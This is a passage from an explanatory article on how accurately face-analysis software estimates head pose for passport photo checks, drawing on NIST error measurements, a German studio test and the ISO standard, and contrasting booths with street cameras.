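| Pitch | Camera at different heights, person standing | 6.1° | 9.1° |
| Pitch | Camera at different heights, person seated | 5.2° | 8.7° |
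| Pitch | Head raised or lowered, angle read from a matching 3D head | 4.0° | 5.5° |
| Roll | Mugshots rotated by software | 0.9° | 1.5° |

Most of these errors are at or above the 5-degree limit, but they exaggerate the problem for a passport booth. The yaw tests include faces turned far to the side, and NIST counts a face that the software doesn't find as an error of 45 degrees for yaw or roll and 30 degrees for pitch. In a booth, a missed face just means another attempt. A few algorithms also report angles with the wrong sign, which makes their errors look very large.

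Some of the error probably comes from the test itself. People asked to look at a target may not turn their heads by exactly the intended angle, which could explain why yaw errors were larger for those photographs than for ones where NIST measured the angle by turning a 3D head to match the photograph. In March 2024, NIST also raised all the true pitch values in the seated set by 10 degrees, twice the permitted pitch, to correct a systematic offset that may have come from a different definition of a level head.

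The check can work despite these errors because the limits leave the wide margin seen in the German studio test. If the software measures a yaw of 9 degrees as 5, it accepts a photograph it should have refused, but this would probably do no harm. If it makes the opposite mistake, the person has to spend a few seconds on another photograph.

A street camera gets no such second attempt, because a passer-by may not know it is there and won't stop to lift their chin. According to ISO (2025), the standard's use cases mainly concern people who consent to the processing of their biometric data or whose capture is authorised.

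Rejecting images taken from steep angles would also exclude faces that a matcher can recognise. In the German test, about 83% of the images taken from 45 degrees below still matched, but a 5-degree limit would have rejected all of them.

Pose estimates can help choose the most frontal frame from a street video of somebody walking past. This works better for yaw than for pitch, because people often turn their heads from side to side as they walk. If the camera is high on a wall, every frame may show the face from above, and mounting the camera lower would help more than choosing between frames.
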